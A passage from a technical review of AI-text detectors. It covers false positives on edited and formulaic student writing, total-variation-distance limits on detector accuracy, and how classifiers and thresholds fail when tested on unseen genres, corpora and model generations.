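Comparing the original and edited versions of each text is more reliable because the author and subject stay the same. After editing, scores on Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ rose, while MAGE and RADAR scored the texts as more human. Heavier editing generally came with larger score shifts. On MAGE, the average score fell by 0.03 among the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 among the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained no more than about 4% of the variation in score changes for any detector, and Park and colleagues consider the shifts large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors. They say the paired changes do not depend on the threshold, which is true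 of the scores but not of the flag rates, because a detector that already flags every original cannot flag more after editing.

Wordvice, which supplied the data and employs one of the study's three authors, sells human editing, so it has a commercial interest in how universities treat edited prose. The claim that its editors used AI tools only to catch mechanical errors rests on the company's own policy. This matters less for the years before ChatGPT, although an author could have drafted a manuscript in another language and used machine translation. The study also includes no original manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show that detectors treat non-native manuscripts worse than native ones.

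### Coursework, theses and abstracts

Park and colleagues' data included few ordinary student assignments. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026), a study in City University of Hong Kong's research repository, by contrast tested 13 commercial and open-source detectors on more than 280,000 samples of student coursework, theses and engineering code. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and on code. They were also significantly biased against science and engineering students, which the study attributes to the formulaic nature of technical writing.

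This collection is larger than the set of 91 TOEFL essays, so its results are harder to dismiss. Length probably explains part of the gap between theses and coursework, because counts and averages are more stable in longer texts. Length alone would not explain a gap between subjects.

That gap may not hold outside student work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) applied two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, to academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025. At the same threshold, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, and both rates were far higher outside science and engineering. The study calls these flag rates rather than false-positive rates because some abstracts may involve undisclosed AI use. If such use was more common outside the sciences, correct flags could explain the difference between fields. Otherwise the two results conflict, and the formulaic style of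 technical writing would not be enough to explain which subjects have more false positives. Abstracts are conventional in every field, and a humanities abstract may resemble a model's default prose more than a list of chemical measurements does.

Conventions can also differ between sections of one paper. Mikros cites a 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, presumably because their sentences tend to report findings in a standard form. A single false-positive rate for "academic writing" would average literature reviews with sections where the writer has more freedom.

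### Writing, training data or threshold

The choice of threshold explains the highest false-flag rates, and it is the easiest thing to change. Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged 40% of the formal native essays when its threshold allowed 1% false flags on reference human texts, but only 5.5% when the threshold was set to catch 90% of machine texts from its training domains. In practice, a detector must also catch text from models that were not in its training data, and at the threshold needed to catch 90% of that text, the same detector flagged 69% of formal human writing from other collections. Adjusting the threshold for formal writers reduced their false-flag rate from 68% to 42% in one test, but a more aggressive adjustment raised another group's rate to as high as 80%.

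Training data has a larger and more useful effect. With the same 14 features, a classifier reached an F1 of 0.60 on student essays when trained on abstracts and 0.91 when trained on essays. ETS obtained low error rates from a handful of features and thousands of matched essays. The only real remedy Smirnov found for the over-flagging of formal prose was to train on labelled examples of formal human writing. A testing organisation can collect such examples under supervision, but a teacher who writes a new question each term has perhaps thirty answers to it and cannot be certain who wrote them.

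The ETS results show that formulaic writing does not fully explain false positives. With matched training, classifiers had false positive rates of only 1–4% and still caught most machine essays from the models used in training, which would have been impossible if formulaic essays carried no signal. Ordinary test takers evidently still differed from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in errors, variety or predictability. A likelihood ratio near 1 therefore describes some formulaic essays but not the whole genre. It fits best when a careful student has proofread a conventional essay, because proofreading removes the mistakes that would have pointed to a person.

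Better training would teach a classifier to score those essays close to the middle. It could not separate the human essays from the machine-generated ones, because the overlap between the two groups sets a formal limit on any detector that sees only the text. Students also cannot easily avoid being flagged by changing how they write. Smirnov estimated that some formal native essays would have to become less typical than up to 76% of natural human writing before the detector stopped flagging them, compared with 10–29% for journalism. With the strictest detectors, much of the flagged formal writing could not be changed enough to pass and remain coherent.

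## The best accuracy any detector could reach

A developer whose classifier misjudges formulaic essays can add features, collect more training texts or switch to a neural network, but some errors will remain regardless. The lowest possible error rate depends on how much human and machine writing differ, and statisticians have a standard measure of that difference.

### Total variation distance

Let H be the probability of each possible text when a person answers an assignment, and M the same for a model. Nobody can write these probabilities down, but any detector's success depends on them. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H give to the same set of texts:

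TV(M, H) = max |M(A) − H(A)| = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

The maximum is over every set A of texts, and the sum is over every text x. TV is 0 if people and the model write each text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose that all essays fall into three types, with these invented probabilities:

| Type of essay | Human | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no slips | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
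| Conventional, some slips | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Irregular | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.80, so TV is half that, 0.40. The best rule flags every essay of the top type, which catches 60% of machine essays and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. The difference between those rates equals TV, and no other rule has a larger difference. With equal numbers of human and machine essays, this rule is wrong 30% of the time. Schnell derives the general formula for the lowest possible error rate on such a mix, ½(1 − TV). Error-free detection needs a TV of 1, which would mean that no person could ever write anything a model might write.

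### A ceiling on AUC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to limit the AUC of any detector. At a given threshold, the texts that a detector flags form one particular set A. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that set under M, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is its probability under H, so

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

On a graph of TPR against FPR, the detector's curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches the top. The area above that line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting it from the whole square gives

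AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so the limit applies to classical, neural and likelihood-based detectors. A school can catch 90% of machine essays while flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human essays is at least 0.89.

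For most pairs of human and machine distributions, even the best detector falls short of this AUC. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any human distribution, there is some machine distribution for which the best detector reaches it, but that machine distribution is unusual. A share of the machine texts equal to TV must be texts that no person would write, and an equal share of the human texts must be ones the model would never write.

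In a more realistic case, a detector already uses all the evidence in each text, and its scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for human and machine texts. If the means are d standard deviations apart, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions is 2Φ(d/2) − 1 and the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If the mean scores of human and machine texts are two standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.92. To wrongly flag only 1% of human texts, the detector needs a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human mean. That is 0.33 above the machine mean, so the detector catches only 37% of machine texts. If the means are half a standard deviation apart, the AUC is 0.64 and the same threshold is 1.83 above the machine mean, so the detector catches about 3%.

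| Distance between means | TV | AUC ceiling | Actual AUC | TPR ceiling at 1% FPR | Actual TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 69% | 37% |
| 0.5 SD | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 21% | 3% |

The ceiling on AUC is fairly close to what the best detector actually reaches, but the ceiling on the true-positive rate is far too high at a strict threshold. When the means are two standard deviations apart, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates equals TV only at the midpoint between the means. At that threshold the detector catches 84% of machine texts but wrongly flags 16% of human ones, which is too many for any school to accept.

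### Why features cannot raise the ceiling

A classical classifier uses only a text's feature values, so it must treat texts with the same values alike. Any rule about features is also a rule about texts, since it flags every text with certain values, but many rules about texts can't be expressed in terms of the features. Because the classifier has fewer rules to choose from, the largest gap it can achieve between its true positive and false positive rates is at most TV, the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text.

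In the three-type example, suppose the only feature is whether an essay has a conventional structure. The top two types merge into one, with probability 0.70 for people and 0.95 for the model, and TV falls from 0.40 to 0.25. No classifier using only this feature can recover the difference, because the feature doesn't record slips. Adding features never lowers the best possible accuracy, but a classifier with many features and few training texts may fall further short of it. For a neural detector that reads the raw text, the best possible accuracy is at least as high, but training may not bring the detector close to it.

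A ceiling computed from whole texts can also be too high to be useful. Kirchenbauer and colleagues object that a language model picks its words with a pseudorandom number generator. A starting number, or seed, fixes the generator's output, so for a given prompt the model can write only as many texts as there are seeds. A person is extremely unlikely to write any of those exact texts, so TV is almost 1 and the bound puts no real limit on accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector without the seed cannot exploit this in any feasible computing time. They prove that the original bound still holds for detectors that run in feasible time, apart from a negligible correction.

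### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that Sadasivan and colleagues had been too pessimistic, because TV grows with the amount of text. Suppose the mean human and machine scores on a single passage are half a standard deviation apart, and a detector has sixteen independent passages from the same unknown source. Averaging the sixteen scores leaves the difference in means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √16, or 4. The means are now two standard deviations apart, so the AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.92, and the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 3% to 37%.

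As long as TV is above zero, enough independent passages will make the two sources as distinguishable as desired. The number needed grows with 1/TV². The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues gives n = ln(2/(1 − a))/TV² passages for a target AUC of a, which is about 80 for a TV of 0.2 and a target of 0.92. Sixteen are enough in the bell-curve case because the proof uses only the number of passages that fall in the set models are more likely than people to produce, and the scores carry more information than that.

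They also state, incorrectly, that the best detector reaches the AUC ceiling for any pair of distributions. In the earlier example, its AUC is 0.92 and the ceiling is 0.95. The best detector does always reach the lowest possible sum of the two error rates, at one threshold.

Their experiments used 500 human passages from each of two sources, news and Wikipedia, and matching text from GPT-2. Logistic regression and random forests on TF-IDF weights did better on longer passages, which fits the theory. Their estimate of the best possible AUC, based on the frequencies of word sequences, is less convincing. It rose from 58% for single words to 97% for sequences of six, but most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of this size, so two sets of human articles would also seem almost entirely different. They also found that giving a logistic regression two passages instead of one raised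 its AUC from 73% to 97%. Averaging two independent normal scores would raise it only to about 81%, so something besides the extra evidence probably contributed.

Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind cases such as a social media account with hundreds of posts, but a teacher has only one essay. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment, and that sentences in a document are often correlated. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, also distinguishes chatbots, which anyone can prompt repeatedly, from student essays.

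The opening of a stock essay settles much of what follows. If the writer announces that technology has advantages and disadvantages, a paragraph on each is almost certain, so a later "On the other hand" gives a detector little new evidence. Personal habits also persist, so a student whose careful first paragraph looks machine-like will probably write a careful second one. Averaging over passages cancels random variation between them but not a tendency they all share.

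Even a moderate correlation has a large effect. Suppose the scores of any two passages in an essay have a correlation of 0.3. The average of sixteen scores then has a standard deviation of √((1 + 15 × 0.3)/16), or 0.59, instead of the 0.25 it would have if the scores were independent. The means are only 0.85 standard deviations apart, and the detector catches about 7% of machine essays at a 1% false-positive rate. The sixteen passages provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. However long the essay is, the means cannot be more than 0.5/√0.3, or 0.91, standard deviations apart.

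Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent sentences. They measure dependence by ρ, the weight that earlier sentences have in predicting the next one, and assume that a text contains several independent topics. If an essay has only one topic, their proof works only when ρ is below about half the TV of one sentence. For example, if the TV is 0.2 and ρ is just over 0.1, the proof gives no guarantee, however long the essay is.

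Length also helps less when some of the machine's sentences are typical of human writing. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves that if a share α of the machine text is human-like, the effective distance falls to (1 − α) × TV. The length needed grows with the inverse square of that distance, so a text that is half human-like must be four times as long to provide the same evidence.

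### Do better models come closer to human writing?

The pessimistic forecast depends on TV shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this in two small experiments. In one, they trained simple neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly. TV fell as the networks grew. In the other, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each token with its group. The estimated TV again fell as the models grew. But grouping tokens discards information, as features do, so these estimates can only understate the real distance, and they could fall even if it stayed the same.

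*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection will work only until models approximate human text well enough, which they are trained to do. The argument relies on Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much more surprising human text is to the model than to a perfect predictor, and pretraining reduces it. But KL adds up over a whole text. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1, the total must be no more than 0.02, or about 0.00003 per token for a 600-token essay. Once the total reaches 2, or about 0.003 per token, the inequality guarantees only that TV is at most 1, which is always true. A model can therefore predict each word very well while its essays remain easy to distinguish from human ones.

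Developers also tune their models after pretraining. Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a classifier with accuracy a on equal numbers of human and machine texts implies a TV of at least 2a − 1. In the results from Reinhart and colleagues described earlier, accuracy was about 75% on Llama 3 base models, which implies a TV of at least 0.5, and 93–98% on the tuned versions, which implies at least 0.86 to 0.96. Tuning therefore probably increased the distance.

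*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) also found that tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and word types than the base models of 2023. The models wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and first three words, and the study analysed the grammar of each sentence. The newspaper's own prose changed little between 2023 and 2025. Part of the difference between the models may come from prompting, since the base models continued a text and the tuned ones followed instructions. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, the model that best matched human variation was also a base model.

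Newer models' writing is not obviously closer to human writing. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six of them imitated individual reviewers. On a t-SNE plot, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster, and those by GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2 were among the furthest from the human reviews. These distances are weak evidence, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

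This evidence doesn't show that TV will stay large, because it concerns how models write when companies tune them for helpfulness. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that someone could train a model specifically to imitate a group of people. A narrow style raises TV overall, because people write many things that the model never would, but it also concentrates the model's output near the writing of people who share that style.

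### One distance for each kind of writing

The bound holds for any two distributions, including the essays of one class or one person. The TV for all writing can therefore differ greatly from the TV for a particular genre. Suppose that people and a model both write 90% loose prose, with a TV of 0.95, and 10% formulaic essays, with a TV of 0.2. If a reader can always tell which genre a text belongs to, the overall TV is the weighted average, 0.875, and the ceiling on AUC is 0.99. For the formulaic essays alone, the ceiling is 0.68. The overall TV can also mislead when the human and machine texts differ in genre. If all the human texts are letters and all the machine texts are essays, TV is close to 1 even if a model's letters would be indistinguishable from a person's.

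Detectors have done well on some single genres. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), logistic regression on Biber's grammatical features, fitted separately to each register, had an AUC above 0.9 in every one. By the bound, the TV in each register must be at least 0.55 for the models and prompts tested. The near-perfect accuracy of ETS's detector on GRE essays implies a TV near 1 between those essays and ChatGPT's. But a register is a broad category, and neither study tested carefully proofread essays separately.

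Garland gives each student a separate distribution. If a school promises that no student faces more than a 1% risk of a false flag, the share of machine essays it catches cannot exceed 1% plus the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the closest student's. If that distance is 0.05, the school catches at most 6% of machine essays. This limit comes from the variety of students, so it would remain even if models stopped changing.

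Garland also calculates the effect on a school's average false-positive rate. If 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05 of the model and a detector catches 80% of machine essays, those students face a false-positive rate of at least 75%, which adds at least 7.5 percentage points to the rate for the whole school. The 10% and the 0.05 are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. A distance of 0.05 would also be hard for one person to meet, because the student would have to produce almost the same range of essays as the model, in almost the same proportions, including its opinions and examples.

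A group's pooled writing can be much closer to a model's output than any one member's writing is. Suppose one student always writes text 1, another always writes text 2, and the model writes each half the time. Each student's total variation distance (TV) from the model is 0.5, but if their writing is pooled in equal amounts, the distance is 0. A detector that does not know which student submitted the text can do no better than guess. Under Garland's bound for groups, a group's average false-positive rate is at least the detector's true-positive rate minus the TV between the model and the group's pooled writing.

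The distance between students' writing and a model's depends on the assignment. Garland expects the two to be more alike in a 500-word summary of a set article, because the task restricts both, and expects most students to write less like a model when reflecting on personal experience. A school could estimate the distance by training a classifier on each group's essays, but the formula 2a − 1 gives only a minimum, because low accuracy may mean either that a group's writing overlaps with the model's or that the classifier is poor. High accuracy does show that the two are distinguishable.

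## Testing on new genres and new language models

In hold-out testing for genres and language models, as for assignments, the developer trains the classifier on some and tests it on the rest.

The corpus can be arranged as a grid with a row for each genre and a column for each language model. To test on an unseen genre, the developer leaves one row out of training and tests on it. To test on an unseen model, the developer does the same with a column. The hardest version leaves out a row and a column together and tests on the cell where they cross. The developer repeats the test for every row, column or cell and averages the scores. Testing on an unseen genre changes both the human and the machine texts, but testing on an unseen model changes only the machine texts, so the human writing still comes from familiar genres.

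### Leaving out a genre, a model family or both

El Attar and colleagues ran all three tests on a linear support vector machine with 284 features. They used an updated version of MAGE, a public benchmark with ten genres, including news, stories, reviews and scientific writing. Its 30 language models belong to seven families, such as OPT and Llama. Each model received the first 30 words of a human text and continued it.

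| Left out of training | Macro F1 on familiar texts | Macro F1 on unseen texts | AUC on familiar texts | AUC on unseen texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One genre | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| One model family | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.985 | 0.957 |
| One genre and one family | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.988 | 0.951 |

The scores on familiar texts come from classifiers trained and tested on the same genre, the same model family, or the same combination of genre and model family.

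Macro F1 fell by ten points on average when the classifier was tested on a new genre. It fell from 0.93 to 0.70 on five-sentence stories and from 0.92 to 0.71 on short news items, but rose slightly on scientific writing, from 0.91 to 0.93. The three genres with the largest drops were among the four that differed most from the rest, mainly in features that grow with length, such as the numbers of characters and syllables. The classifier had probably learned in part how long human and machine texts tend to be. When the model family was also new, average macro F1 ranged from 0.43 on SQuAD, a set of encyclopedia passages, to 0.81 on scientific writing.

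The scores for model families are not comparable with those for genres, because macro F1 falls when one class is rare, even if the error rates for each class stay the same. A test on one genre has about as many machine texts as human ones. A test on one family appears to keep all the human texts but only that family's machine texts, which leaves six or seven human texts for each machine text on average.

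The effect is visible in the results, where unseen families with more models always scored higher. EleutherAI and GLM, with two models each, scored 0.53 and 0.56, and OPT, with nine, scored 0.72. A classifier that flagged 30% of human texts and caught 95% of machine texts from every family would score about 0.57 on EleutherAI and 0.74 on OPT, only because the proportions of human and machine texts differ. So the scores are not evidence that EleutherAI's models write more like people than OPT's do.

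### Good ranking, wrong labels

When both the genre and the model family were new to the classifier, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.69, but AUC fell only from 0.988 to 0.951. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the threshold, which was set on the training texts. If every text in a new genre scores higher than its counterparts in training, machine texts still mostly rank above human ones, but many human texts end up above the old threshold, a problem called threshold drift.

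El Attar and colleagues report an average recall of 0.81, which is the mean of the shares of human and machine texts that the classifier labelled correctly. Accuracy was only 0.69, and about 87% of the test texts were human, so the classifier must have done worse on human texts. Solving for the two shares gives a rough estimate of 65% of human texts and 97% of machine texts labelled correctly, or a false-positive rate of about 35%. These rates imply a macro F1 of 0.62 on this mix, close to the reported 0.60. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, they would give 0.80.

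If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates put the two means about 2.3 standard deviations apart, with the threshold much closer to the human mean. The AUC would then be about 0.95, which also matches. Moving the threshold would have these effects:

| Threshold | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| As learned in training | 35% | 97% |
| Halfway between the two means | 13% | 87% |
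| Set for 1% false positives | 1% | 47% |

Resetting the threshold would fix most of the problem, but the developer needs human texts from the new genre to do it. Even then, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would miss about half of the machine texts if the school allows it to falsely flag no more than 1% of human texts.

Neural detectors have the same weakness. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten genres and tested it on the tenth, for each genre in turn. The average AUC was 0.934, but the detector rated 60.4% of the human texts at least 95% likely to be machine-generated. A teacher who saw such a score could not tell from it that the detector had not been trained on that genre.

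Scores can also drift too low, so that a detector misses machine text. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested a RoBERTa detector on short texts unlike its training data. The detector's scores separated human from machine texts well, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it caught only 48% of the machine texts. A second RoBERTa detector, trained on other data, had an AUC of 0.806, meaning its scores for human and machine texts overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them cleanly.

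*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) measured how well detection thresholds transfer between benchmarks. It set thresholds for eight detectors, including its own likelihood-based one, so that each flagged at most 5% of the human texts in one benchmark. On another benchmark, the same thresholds flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of human texts, depending on the detector. A published false-positive rate therefore needs a description of the human texts used to measure it.

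Resetting the threshold does not help a detector whose scores no longer separate machine text from human text. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested threshold adjustment on social-media posts about disasters. The likelihood-based detector Binoculars caught 1.8% of machine posts at its own threshold and 3.2% at one adjusted to disaster posts. Several other detectors caught many more, but only by flagging most of the human posts as well.

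### Which features carried over

El Attar and colleagues ran ablations to find out which features their classifier depended on. They sorted the features into eleven groups and retrained the classifier without each group in turn.

By far the most important group has only three features, which the paper calls measures of lexical richness: the type-token ratio, the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and a count of rare words. With all genres and models represented in training, removing this group lowered macro F1 from 0.83 to 0.69, while removing any other group lowered it by at most 1.5 points. When the researchers left out one genre at a time, removing the three features lowered the score in all ten cases, by 2 points on SQuAD and 28 on one of the news collections.

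They also trained the classifier on the whole benchmark and tested it on four new genres: news articles, film reviews, medical abstracts and dialogues. The machine texts came from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, neither of which had supplied training texts. The full classifier scored 0.81. Without the lexical-richness features it scored 0.58, and with only those features it scored 0.89, so the other 281 features lowered the score on these texts. Removing the 58 features for word forms, such as tense and number, raised the full classifier's score by three points. A classifier with many features can learn patterns in its training genres that don't exist elsewhere.

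Longformer, a neural detector, did better than the support vector machine on the original benchmark, with a macro F1 of 0.91 against 0.83. On the four new genres, Longformer fell to 0.70 and the support vector machine only to 0.81. Their AUCs there were almost equal, at 0.89 and 0.88, so Longformer's drop in F1 came more from a badly placed threshold than from poor ranking.

Results varied widely across the four genres in the average. On news articles, the full classifier scored 0.98 against GPT-4 and 0.99 against GPT-5.6. On dialogues, it scored 0.49 and 0.44. Its AUCs were also lowest on dialogues, at 0.83 and 0.76, so a new threshold could have recovered only part of the loss.

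The rare-word count would be hard for a school to use because it covers words that occur only once in the whole training or test split, and a teacher checking one essay has no such collection. The same essay can also get different values in different collections, since a word is more likely to be unique among the 60,000 texts of the test split than among the 343,000 of the training split. This may have contributed to the drift in scores.

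### An F1 of 0.8 with most human texts flagged

Even when a benchmark holds out one genre for testing, the same researchers have collected the training and test texts, prompted the language models with the same kind of instruction and cleaned the texts in the same way. Testing on a separately built corpus removes these similarities as well.

Pudasaini and colleagues did this with two contest collections, the 2025 PAN texts and a much larger set from a contest at the COLING conference, which includes student essays, peer reviews, scientific papers and other genres. They chose the best 30 of their 38 features for each collection and trained four classical classifiers. The last row of the table gives the F1 of a rule that labels every text "machine".

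| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Flag everything | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Classifiers trained on PAN had F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.97 on PAN but 0.67 to 0.77 on COLING. Training on COLING seemed to transfer better, and Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that its greater variety may have helped. But about 64% of the PAN texts and 63% of the COLING texts in these tests are machine-generated, so flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.78 on PAN and 0.77 on COLING. Most of the cross-corpus scores are no better than that.

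Such a score does not prove that a classifier flags nearly everything, because a mixture of misses and false flags can produce the same F1. For the random forest trained and tested on COLING, the paper gives the counts:

| True origin | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 6,141 | 139 | 6,280 |
| Human | 2,753 | 967 | 3,720 |

The forest caught 98% of the machine texts but wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones, or 74%. The paper reports an F1 of 0.80, and these counts give 0.81. Pudasaini and colleagues compare the reported score with the contest's leaderboard, where it would rank seventh. However, the contest's official measure was macro F1, which is only about 0.61 on these counts because the F1 for human texts is 0.40.

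The PAN scores are also less comparable with the contest's leaderboard than they appear. The reported error rates match whole numbers of texts in PAN's validation set (6.03%, for example, is 77 of 1,277 human texts), which suggests that the scores come from that set. The contest ranked its entrants on a harder final test.

The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score for a text among its features, to see what the forest relied on. The number of paragraphs had the most influence. Half of the human texts that the forest classified correctly had 17 paragraphs or more, while the median was one paragraph for both the machine texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged. Paragraph breaks depend heavily on where a text was copied from, so a student's essay that loses its line breaks in a submission box will look more like the flagged texts even if the words are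 the same.

The next measure was the compression ratio, which is a text's size after gzip compression divided by its original size. Repetitive prose has a low ratio. Among the texts that the forest classified correctly, the median was 0.51 for machine texts and 0.52 for human texts. The averages were further apart, at 0.54 and 0.63, because of a minority of unusual texts.

Many of those are probably very short. A text of 14 words has few repeated strings to compress, and gzip adds 18 bytes to every file, which raises the ratio by about 0.2 for a text of 80 characters. The most common length was 14 words among the machine texts that the forest missed and 34 words among the human texts it wrongly flagged. The wrongly flagged human texts averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it classified correctly. Pudasaini and colleagues recommend setting a minimum length, which would remove the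 worst cases but not the dependence on paragraph breaks.

The classifier trained on PAN relied mainly on a different feature, the variety of parts of speech. The two classifiers also failed on different language models. The researchers collected 761 texts by GPT-5.2, 1,049 by DeepSeek V3.2 and 228 by Gemini 3 Pro, all models released after both collections were complete. The support vector machine trained on PAN missed 23% of the GPT-5.2 texts and under 1% of the others. The random forest trained on COLING missed 18% of the Gemini texts and between 3% and 4% of the others. The test included no human texts, so it couldn't measure how many the classifiers would wrongly flag at these low miss rates. The random forest's results on COLING suggest that it would flag many.

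Pudasaini and colleagues got much better results by combining all four classifiers into an ensemble, which they tested on Ghostbuster, a third collection that covers essays, news and creative writing. For the classifiers trained on PAN, average F1 rose from 0.64 for the support vector machine alone to 0.95 for the ensemble. For those trained on COLING, it rose from 0.79 for the random forest alone to 0.87 for the ensemble.

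The support vector machine was in the comparison because it had the highest F1 on PAN, but at least some of the other three classifiers must have transferred to Ghostbuster far better, since averaging seldom improves a score by 31 points if all the members are equally weak. A developer choosing a single classifier by its in-domain score would have discarded those classifiers. The experiment therefore supports keeping several classifiers and comparing them on a corpus that none of them has seen.

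### Why lexical diversity points in different directions

El Attar and colleagues found that lexical richness was the only signal that helped in every unseen genre and model family. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* supports this, reporting that machine texts were about two standard deviations more diverse than human ones across its five genres. But in Pudasaini and colleagues' averages, the type-token ratio is higher in machine texts than in human texts on PAN, lower on COLING, and equal on Ghostbuster.

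Length explains part of the conflict, because the human texts are longer on average in all three corpora. The rough square-root rule for vocabulary growth gives the human ratio at the length of the machine texts:

| Corpus | Human words | Machine words | Human ratio | Machine ratio | Human ratio at machine length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 695 | 575 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.61 |
| COLING | 260 | 238 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.65 |
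| Ghostbuster | 587 | 476 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.55 |

After the adjustment, human writing is more diverse in all three. The result for PAN depends on the adjustment rule, because the two groups are equally diverse if the rule assumes slightly faster vocabulary growth.

Lengths can differ much more in MAGE. El Attar and colleagues print a human football report of 978 tokens with a ratio of 0.28 and a Llama continuation of 160 tokens with a ratio of 0.68. By the same rule, the first 160 tokens of the human report would also have a ratio of about 0.68. In another pair, the human report has 1,191 tokens and a ratio of 0.29, and the model's version has 190 tokens and a ratio of 0.56. The first 190 tokens of the human report would have a ratio of about 0.73, making them more diverse than the model's version.

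They chose these pairs to illustrate cases where lexical richness mattered most, so the pairs are not typical of the benchmark. The pairs do show how a classifier could use the ratio to recognise short continuations. The same may apply to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint*, where the human texts include whole web pages but model outputs were capped at 1,024 tokens.

The human texts also differ between corpora. COLING has ordinary posts, articles and abstracts, while PAN has novels and disguised pieces. Genre matters in Arabic too. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed (2026), in *Arabic machine-generated text detection*, report that the differences between human and machine text vary notably between academic and social-media writing.

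The usefulness of lexical features also depends on the generator. Many of MAGE's machine texts come from small or early models, and the features helped with those families. When El Attar and colleagues trained and tested within one family, removing the features lowered the score by 9.5 points for FLAN-T5 and 5.7 for BigScience, but raised it slightly for OpenAI's models and GLM.

Length is the easiest of these causes to control. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length. The machine answers came from ChatGPT in one corpus and Mistral 7B in the other. Boosted trees with more than 60 features, including perplexity and the rate of stock phrases, had an AUC of 0.9996 on the corpus they were trained on and 0.904 on the other. A random forest with 22 simpler features had an AUC of 0.634 across corpora. Matching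 lengths removes one accidental difference, but the classifiers still performed much worse when the genre and the generator changed.

A feature can help in every held-out genre of a benchmark because people write in a certain way, or because one procedure made all the machine texts short. Stable performance within one benchmark is therefore limited evidence that the feature reflects how people write. Before relying on lexical diversity, a developer should compare human and machine texts of equal length and check that the difference has the same direction in at least two corpora.

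### From one model generation to the next

Hao isolated the effect of the generator. Seven GPT models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each wrote 400 essays of about 500 words. All the essays, human and machine, answered the same two GRE questions. For each model, Hao trained boosted trees on 300 of its essays and 100 human ones. The features were the perplexity of the whole essay under GPT-2 and statistics on how perplexity varied across its sentences, including the lowest and highest values. Hao then tested every detector on essays by all seven models and on a single set of 100 human essays.

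Every detector did well on essays from the model it had trained on. Detectors trained on any one of five OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) also worked on the other four, with AUCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. Detectors trained on OpenAI's newer o4-mini or GPT-5 worked on essays from both of those models but did poorly on essays from the older five, and detectors trained on the older models did poorly on the newer two.

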